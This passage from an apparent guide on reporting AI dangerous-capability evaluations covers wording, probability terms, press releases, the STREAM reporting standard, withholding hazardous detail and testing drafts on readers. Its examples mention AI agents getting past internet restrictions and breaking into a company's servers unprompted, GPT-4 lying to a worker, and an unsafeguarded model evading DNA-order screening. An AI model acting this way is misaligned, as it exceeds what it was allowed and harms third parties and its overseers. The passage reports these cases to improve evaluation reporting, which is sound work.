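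The prison-guard experiment suggests that a label alone does little, so the evaluator should also print an ordinary run beside the striking one. She should decide in advance how to choose it, for example at random, so that she can't pick one that suits her argument. No study described here has tested whether a second transcript corrects readers' impressions, but it at least gives them another example to remember.

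Evaluators should report rare behaviour, because even a low rate can produce many cases over enough runs. They should publish the example along with the rate.

### Verbs and metaphors

The argument over whether OpenAI's agents "went rogue" was partly about what "rogue" means, so people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about the headline. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward rejects the word because the agent was pursuing the task it had been given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, accepts it in the sense that the agent's behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended.

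"Escaped" has a similar problem. The agents got past the restrictions on their internet access, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models' weights kept running on OpenAI's computers, so they had not copied themselves to somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach. Readers could wrongly take "escaped" to mean that the models are now loose on the internet.

Such words can also affect whom readers blame. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that talk of rogue models suggests an intent that doesn't exist and lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for poor engineering. Her worry is reasonable, although a company can be at fault for weak containment and also have models that do things it never wanted.

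Even careful writers sometimes describe models as having motives. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* warns against assigning human motives to the models, but also states that they "simply wanted to find out more information".

Experiments on such language have had mixed results. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 260 people chatted with what they thought was an AI agent. Human operators secretly wrote its replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the agent to each participant. Some descriptions compared the agent to someone highly competent, such as a trained professional, and others to someone with low competence, such as a toddler. People rated the agent better after the low-competence descriptions, presumably because it exceeded their expectations.

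In another of the team's studies, people who had not used the agent were more eager to try it if it sounded competent. Readers of capability reports are more like these people, since few of them will test the model themselves. If a report compares a model to an expert hacker, readers may expect it to have an expert's full range of skills and never discover which ones it lacks.

Human-like descriptions do not reliably increase trust. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) found no overall difference in trust when 954 people read descriptions of fictitious AI products in either human-like or more mechanical language. In an experiment with 2,165 people, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) found that a system that called itself "I" seemed more accurate than one that called itself "the system", but on only one of the topics tested.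 The "black box" experiment described earlier found a clearer benefit from plain description, though it changed the AI's logo and manner as well as the wording.

None of these experiments measured beliefs about danger, so the main reason to use plain verbs is accuracy. "Answered 52% of the virology questions correctly" has only one meaning, which makes it more precise than "knows virology." Similarly, an evaluator can write that a model kept looking for an internet connection after its first attempts failed, rather than that it "wanted" internet access.

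Overly technical language can mislead in the other direction. "Unintended outbound network activity" would be a poor description of a break-in at another company. A verb normally used for people is fine when it is the clearest accurate one. GPT-4 wrote that it should make up an excuse and then made one up, so "lied" describes what it did better than "generated an inaccurate response".

### Words for probability

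In 2023, OpenAI summarised ARC's finding as GPT-4 being "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously. One reader might take "probably" to mean 60% and another 95%, and the difference matters a lot for a risk like this.

The psychologist David Budescu has studied this problem in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives such words official definitions. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people what probabilities they thought particular sentences were meant to convey. Their answers differed considerably from the official definitions, even when they could look them up.

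In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the research with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. On average, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If readers of capability reports do the same, "very likely dangerous" will sound less alarming than the evaluator meant, and "very unlikely to be dangerous" will sound more alarming.

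Printing the number range beside the probability term in each sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought readers' interpretations closer to the official ones but did not make them match. A glossary at the back of a capability report is therefore a poor substitute. Writers should also specify what the probability refers to. "A 10% risk" might mean a 10% chance that the model has the capability, that a novice using it will succeed, or that someone will carry out an attack.

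### Press releases and news

Much of the exaggeration in science news, often blamed on journalists, starts before the research reaches them. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper.

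| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases did not get noticeably more coverage. The study was observational, so some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate in the same way. But press releases probably cause much of the exaggeration in the news, because journalists often work directly from them. The TaskRabbit story was similar, since OpenAI's short summary had already left out the human help.

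Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with 312 press releases from nine press offices, which led to 2,257 news stories. For some releases, the researchers proposed changing the headline and main claim to match the strength of the evidence. For others, they proposed adding an explicit statement about whether the study it described could show cause and effect. They proposed both changes for a third group and neither for a fourth.

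News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had assigned the press release a headline and claim that matched the evidence, and in 52% when they hadn't. The difference was small partly because press officers didn't always accept the changes and often wrote cautiously without them. When the team compared releases by what they contained, the figures were 60% for those with a matching headline and claim and 32% for those without. This larger gap is weaker evidence of cause, because the press officers' choices were not random. Neither change reduced coverage.

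### Whether caveats survive

Journalists will usually leave out separate caveats, however well an evaluator writes them, but putting them in the press release gives them some chance of being reported. In the Adams trial, only 20% of news stories included a caveat about cause and effect when the press release contained one, but almost none did when the release lacked one.

The earlier *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner et al., 2016) is more encouraging. Across 996 press releases, the odds that a news story included a caveat were more than nine times as high when the release had one, and releases with caveats got no less coverage.

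A limit seems best placed inside the main claim. In the Adams trial, headlines that matched the evidence carried over into the news much more often than separate caveats did. It is harder to drop the limits from "The model broke into a small practice network with no defenders" than from "The model broke into a network", followed two paragraphs later by a description of the network. The trial isn't a clean test of placement, because a news headline can match the evidence by chance, while an explicit caveat appears only if a journalist copies or adds it.

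The two AI examples fit this advice only partly. Vice reported the "ineffective" finding, which appeared next to the TaskRabbit example, and left out the "cherry picked" warning, which didn't. But OpenAI mentioned the reduced refusals near the top of its July announcement, and Fatimah's story still left them out, although Willison and Scientific American's longer article included them. Good placement makes a caveat more likely to be reported but doesn't guarantee it.

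Evaluators may also worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In the van der Bles experiments described earlier, trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. "Between 7 and 65%" is therefore probably safer than "there is considerable uncertainty about this figure".

Nobody has run the Adams trial with AI results. The health studies also measured what news stories contained, so they can't show whether a caveat that made it into a story changed what readers believed. They followed stories from press offices to news organisations, but many people first hear about an AI result from a screenshot or a social media post.

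### One headline in three versions

Here are three possible headlines about what the Hugging Face incident showed:

| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Overread | OpenAI's AI can now hack into any company it wants |
| Underread | OpenAI's AI looked up test answers after engineers left it online |
| Bounded on both sides | Hundreds of OpenAI agents, tested with reduced safeguards, broke into a real company's servers, though nobody told them to |

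The overread version turns one break-in into a general ability and attributes a desire to the AI. The underread version omits the break-in and wrongly implies that the agents had ordinary internet access. In the bounded version, "hundreds" and "reduced safeguards" keep readers from assuming that a single agent with normal safeguards would do the same. "A real company's servers" and "nobody told them to" make it harder to dismiss the incident as a harmless exercise.

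An evaluator can test such a sentence by deleting each phrase in turn, as a hurried editor might. Deleting "tested with reduced safeguards" leaves the bounded headline true but more alarming. Deleting "though nobody told them to" also leaves it true, but readers could then think it describes a planned exercise. If she expects an editor to shorten the sentence, she should decide which misreading would do more harm and put the phrase that prevents it near the beginning.

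## Checking the report against a standard and testing it on readers

An evaluator who has worked on a test for weeks knows its conditions so well that she may not notice when her draft omits one. A checklist can catch omissions, and a trial on readers can show whether they understand what she included. The most detailed checklist for dangerous-capability reports is STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

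### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers question sets and other benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as hacking. Each group helps to prevent a different misreading:

| Group | What the report has to give | Misreading it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question | Taking a good score on written questions as proof that the model can help build a weapon |
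| Test construction and grading | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers and how graders marked them | Taking a high score on an easy test for expertise, or a low score from overly strict marking for ignorance |
| Elicitation | The model version, safeguards, prompts, tools and computing budget | Taking a refusal or a badly prompted attempt for a lack of ability |
| Performance | Typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Taking one unusual run for the model's normal performance |
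| Baseline | How well people did, who they were and what help they had, or another comparison | Finding a bare number alarming or reassuring with nothing to compare it to |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreement about it | Taking a precaution for a finding, or a close call for a settled one |

Some criteria cover details that evaluators easily overlook. Evaluators have to include a sample question and say whether it is typical, since an unusually hard one would make the whole test look harder than it was. McCaslin and colleagues also expect most reports to need both the average and the best score. In their invented example, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. Readers could underestimate what a persistent attacker might get from the model if they saw only the average, and would expect 68.8% every time if they saw only the best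 run.

The baseline criteria address an error that builds up over several releases. If a company compares each model only with the one before, every release can look like a small step. Five steps of 6 points add up to 30, but no single report would show the total. McCaslin and colleagues call this "ratcheting" and prefer comparisons with human experts, whose performance changes much less.

The interpretation group also requires a forecast of how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. If the developer will release the weights, the report needs a second forecast for the next 12 to 24 months. The report must also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A reader can reasonably trust a verdict reached in two days less than one that took two weeks.

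Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a fuller requirement, which earns a whole point. No single test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. The information has to be in the report itself. A company that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the original paper, because most readers won't look for them there.

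STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. An evaluator who explains who wrote the answer key and admits that nobody checked it can get full marks for that criterion, even if the answers are wrong. A careful test with a two-line description would score badly. A high score therefore means that outsiders have enough information to find a test's faults, and nobody should use it as a safety rating.

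### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two analysts graded the report independently. All three authors then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

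Of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report fully met 8 and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the other 7, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

Those totals combine the best reporting from all three companies, and the descriptions of individual tests were much less complete. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different information. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, while the other two gave human scores without confidence intervals, so each could have improved its report by including what the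 others did.

An omission in OpenAI's o3 report hid an improvement. OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, the virology test in an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. It reported that both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at the test. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could hardly have mentioned that its format differed from the recommended one, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might not distinguish between strong models.

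Missing human scores can hide danger in the same way. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison isn't entirely fair on the virology test, because the experts took it in a harder format.

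All three graders helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people might grade some items differently. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so their low scores don't mean that they ignored it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used a simpler scale and also rated Anthropic's biological and chemical reporting as more detailed than Google DeepMind's.

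Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of a 2026 report, so it is unclear whether the same gaps remain. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

Automated grading might reduce the work that such checks take. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a system in which three language models each judge whether a model's documentation covers a topic in detail, only mentions it or omits it, and the majority decides. That system uses its own list of topics, but the method could work for STREAM. Voting corrects one model's error only if the other two are right. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

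Other organisations have published overlapping lists, and an evaluator who follows STREAM will already have covered most of their items. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for evaluators to disclose the system they tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. The US standards agency NIST sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends giving confidence intervals and not generalising results beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

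### Two views of the same result

A report that met every STREAM criterion would be long, and an official with ten minutes might skip most of it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each result once and showing it differently to specialist and general readers. Its public website covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Each card flags possible problems in four areas: whether someone else could rerun the test, how much of the documentation is missing, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The research view gives specialists a list of the missing settings. The summary view, the default, replaces that list with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also has short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

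Evaluators could use this method for capability reports. If the summary and the technical section draw on the same record, a correction to one also changes the other, and the summary can't make a stronger claim unnoticed. A summary can still leave out too much. The cards reduce the description of a score to a phrase such as "Higher scores rank higher", which is true, but an official can't tell from it whether a score of 60% is worrying.

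Reuel and colleagues also used the cards to audit public reporting. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, and that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score reported by only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 points.

That last figure shows why independent testing is useful, but it isn't a count of errors, because differences can exceed the 5-point cut-off by chance. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two properly conducted runs would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Some of the settings counted as missing may have been in the original documents, because the audit covered only what had reached its database.

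The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed generally liked the cards, and one said they saved a huge amount of time. But this doesn't show that readers draw the right conclusions from the cards, and the team has not yet systematically studied how people use them. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, also recommends usability studies with the intended readers.

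### Withholding hazardous detail

Some details could help an attacker, so an evaluator can't publish everything that STREAM's criteria cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, sorts the information from biological tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025).

| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
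|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, who took part, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and detailed analysis |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Weaknesses that someone could exploit, training data and private test questions |

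The tier can depend on the result. For example, an evaluator would normally name the model she tested, but might not if it had a serious weakness that nobody had fixed. However, readers can draw conclusions from the omission.

Suppose that 10% of an organisation's results are alarming, and that it withholds a particular detail from 80% of its alarming reports and 10% of its harmless ones. A reader who notices that the detail is missing should raise their estimate of the chance that the result is alarming from 10% to 47%, because 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47. An attacker can use the same inference to learn where to look, even though the organisation published nothing dangerous. A reader who treats every omission as proof of danger will be wrong slightly more than half the time.

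The evaluator can avoid much of this by deciding before the test which details to withhold, and then withholding them whatever the result. She should also give the reason for every gap in a few words, such as "withheld for security" or "not tested". The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That is fair to developers, but a reader can't tell from it whether the evaluator left something out for security, never tested it or forgot to record it.

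An evaluator can often replace a hazardous detail with a harmless description of it. In STREAM's example, the evaluator blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but states that the missing passage has four steps and about 600 words, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends explaining how the evaluator created and checked a set of sensitive questions, and possibly adding made-up examples.

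The Frontier Model Forum and STREAM disagree about how much to publish about elicitation. STREAM requires a detailed public description. The Forum places most of that information in its second tier, though it notes that many experts would publish it and suggests at least giving the number of hours spent. The Forum also reports an argument that saying a model can't do something requires more openness than other claims do. This is sensible because a reader who accepts such a claim may drop a precaution.

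McCaslin and colleagues' solution is third-party attestation. The evaluator gives the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. STREAM then gives the same credit as if the details were public. The statement's value depends on how thorough the check was, and "An outside expert reviewed our methods" could describe an hour's reading. A better statement would be, "The institute received all our prompts, reran 10 of the 40 questions and found nothing in the withheld material that would change the conclusion."

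SecureBio has adopted rules of this kind for its own assessments. It states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it doesn't let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so readers can check how the developer presented the findings. It also publishes corrections.

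In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of the OpenAI model without safeguards usually got past a commercial system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The launch version, with safeguards, refused the task. SecureBio's public summary doesn't describe the method but states that it was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. Readers learn that the ability is real, that safeguards affected the result and that there is a practical obstacle. "Inconvenient" is vague, though. A body that had seen the method could attest to how much reassurance readers should take from the word.

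When CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, disagrees with a developer, it helpfully puts its correction directly below the developer's claim. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, quotes the developer's claim that the model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in ability, then comments that GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6 on a CAISI software test. Anyone who copies the developer's claim from that page will see the correction.

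### A finding rewritten

The following example is invented. An evaluator tests Model X on 20 simulated company networks, and it breaks into 6 of them. That is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 54%. Her first draft reads:

> Model X showed that it can autonomously compromise corporate networks, with a 30% success rate. However, it failed most tasks and remains well below expert level, so we do not believe it currently poses a significant risk.

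The first sentence could lead readers to overestimate the system's capability, because it omits that the networks were simulated and had no defenders. The second could lead them to underestimate it, because it presents every failure as a lack of ability and bases a judgement about risk directly on a test score. A journalist could quote either sentence accurately and still mislead readers. Neither sentence gives the number of networks or the experts' results.

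Her second draft reads:

> Working without human help, Model X broke into 6 of 20 simulated company networks that had no active defenders (30%, 95% interval 12 to 54%). We turned off its safeguards and gave it one attempt at each network, with a limit of 10 million tokens. The previous model broke into 2 of the same 20 networks. Twelve professional security testers, with up to eight hours for each network, succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts (55%), and each network was broken into by at least one of them. Model X might still be able to break into some of the other 14 networks, because it reached the token limit on 5 of them and a real attacker could try more than once. We did not test networks with active defenders, so this result does not show whether Model X could break into one. We think there is about a one-in-four chance that it could. Our next test will use 20 defended networks. If the model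 breaks into at least two, we will conclude that it has this ability. If it breaks into none, we will lower our estimate but will not rule the ability out.

The opening sentence states the claim and its most important limits, so someone who copies only that sentence will still be accurate. The experts' results provide a comparison for the 30% and show that every network could be broken into, so faulty tasks don't explain the failures.

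The comparison with the previous model is weaker than it looks. If both of the older model's successes were on networks that Model X also broke into, the two models differ on four networks, all in Model X's favour. When two equally good models differ on four networks, all four differences will favour the same model one time in eight. The draft therefore gives both counts and doesn't claim that Model X is better.

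In the last paragraph, the evaluator commits to a rule before she knows the result. The rule treats success and failure differently because 20 failures would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). An attacker with many targets could do a lot of damage at that rate. To rule the ability out, she would need more networks, several attempts at each, and a larger token limit.

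The rewrite is about five times as long as the original, and an official may have time for only part of it. A two-sentence summary could keep the opening sentence and add: "We did not test it against defended networks, and think there is about a one-in-four chance that it could break into one." The full report would still need to state the model version, the prompts and tools, and how the testers were recruited.

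### Testing a draft on readers

The second draft looks better, but the evaluator wrote it, so she can't judge how it reads to someone new. She can find out by having people each read one of the two drafts and then predict what the model can do. Dreyfuss and Raux used a similar measure when they asked participants to predict ChatGPT's results on mathematics problems.

First, she needs results that readers haven't seen, so she runs Model X many times on several further tasks and leaves the success rates out of both drafts. The tasks should include a close variant of the published test, a harder version and something quite different. If she used only close variants, readers could do well by repeating the 30% they had just read. She must also be able to describe every task safely.

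Next, she recruits people like those who will use the report, such as officials or journalists, rather than colleagues who know the project, and assigns each at random to one draft. Each person reads the draft in about the time a real reader would spend, then answers the same question for every task: "If the model attempted this 100 times, how many times would it succeed?" A small bonus for accuracy encourages people to think about their answers.

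For each answer, she calculates the signed error, which is the prediction minus the actual success rate. A positive error means that the reader expected too much of the model, and a negative error means too little. Invented results might look like this:

| Task | Actual success rate | First draft: mean prediction (error) | Second draft: mean prediction (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into another undefended network | 30% | 40% (+10) | 32% (+2) |
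| Break into a defended network | 5% | 30% (+25) | 12% (+7) |
| Find a flaw in a short program | 85% | 50% (−35) | 70% (−15) |

Readers of the second draft did better on every task. But the average signed error is −2 for the second draft and 0 for the first, where overreading on two tasks cancelled out underreading on the third. Anyone who looked only at these averages would choose the worse draft. She should therefore report the signed error for each task and the average absolute error, which is about 23 points for the first draft and 8 for the second.

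The number of readers depends on how small a difference she wants to detect. Suppose individual predictions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and she wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between the two drafts' mean predictions. At the usual 5% significance level, each draft needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² = 98 readers

or about 100. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Halving the difference to 5 points would quadruple the number to nearly 400 per draft. With only 30 readers per draft, she could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

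She should choose one main task in advance, because with many tasks some difference will probably look significant by chance. The comparison between drafts doesn't depend on how precisely she measured the model, because both groups predict the same success rates. Those rates do matter for deciding which draft is more accurate, so she shouldn't estimate them from a handful of attempts.

A third group who read no report would also be useful. If their predictions were just as accurate, neither draft would have taught readers anything. Because most of the public will see only a news story, she could also ask journalists to summarise each draft in a paragraph and then test the paragraphs the same way. She would need several journalists per draft, since one careless summary could make a good draft look bad.

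A draft may reduce overreading on one task and increase underreading on another. The trial can measure both, but which matters more depends on what readers will do with the report. Whoever runs the trial might therefore also ask readers which precautions they would recommend, since officials could make accurate predictions and still choose the wrong safeguards.

None of the standards, guides and assessments described here reports a randomised trial of this kind on a capability report. STREAM and the reporting tiers are based mainly on expert judgement and experience in other fields, and the cards are based on a literature review and interviews. It is reasonable to expect fuller reports to lead to fewer misreadings, but readers might also miss the important condition among the others.

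A team without the time or money for 200 readers can still ask five outsiders to read the draft and describe, in their own words, what the model can and can't do. If a misreading affects 40% of readers, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five will make it (1 − 0.6⁵), and the team can fix the sentence that caused it before publishing. Five readers are too few to reliably estimate how common a misreading is.
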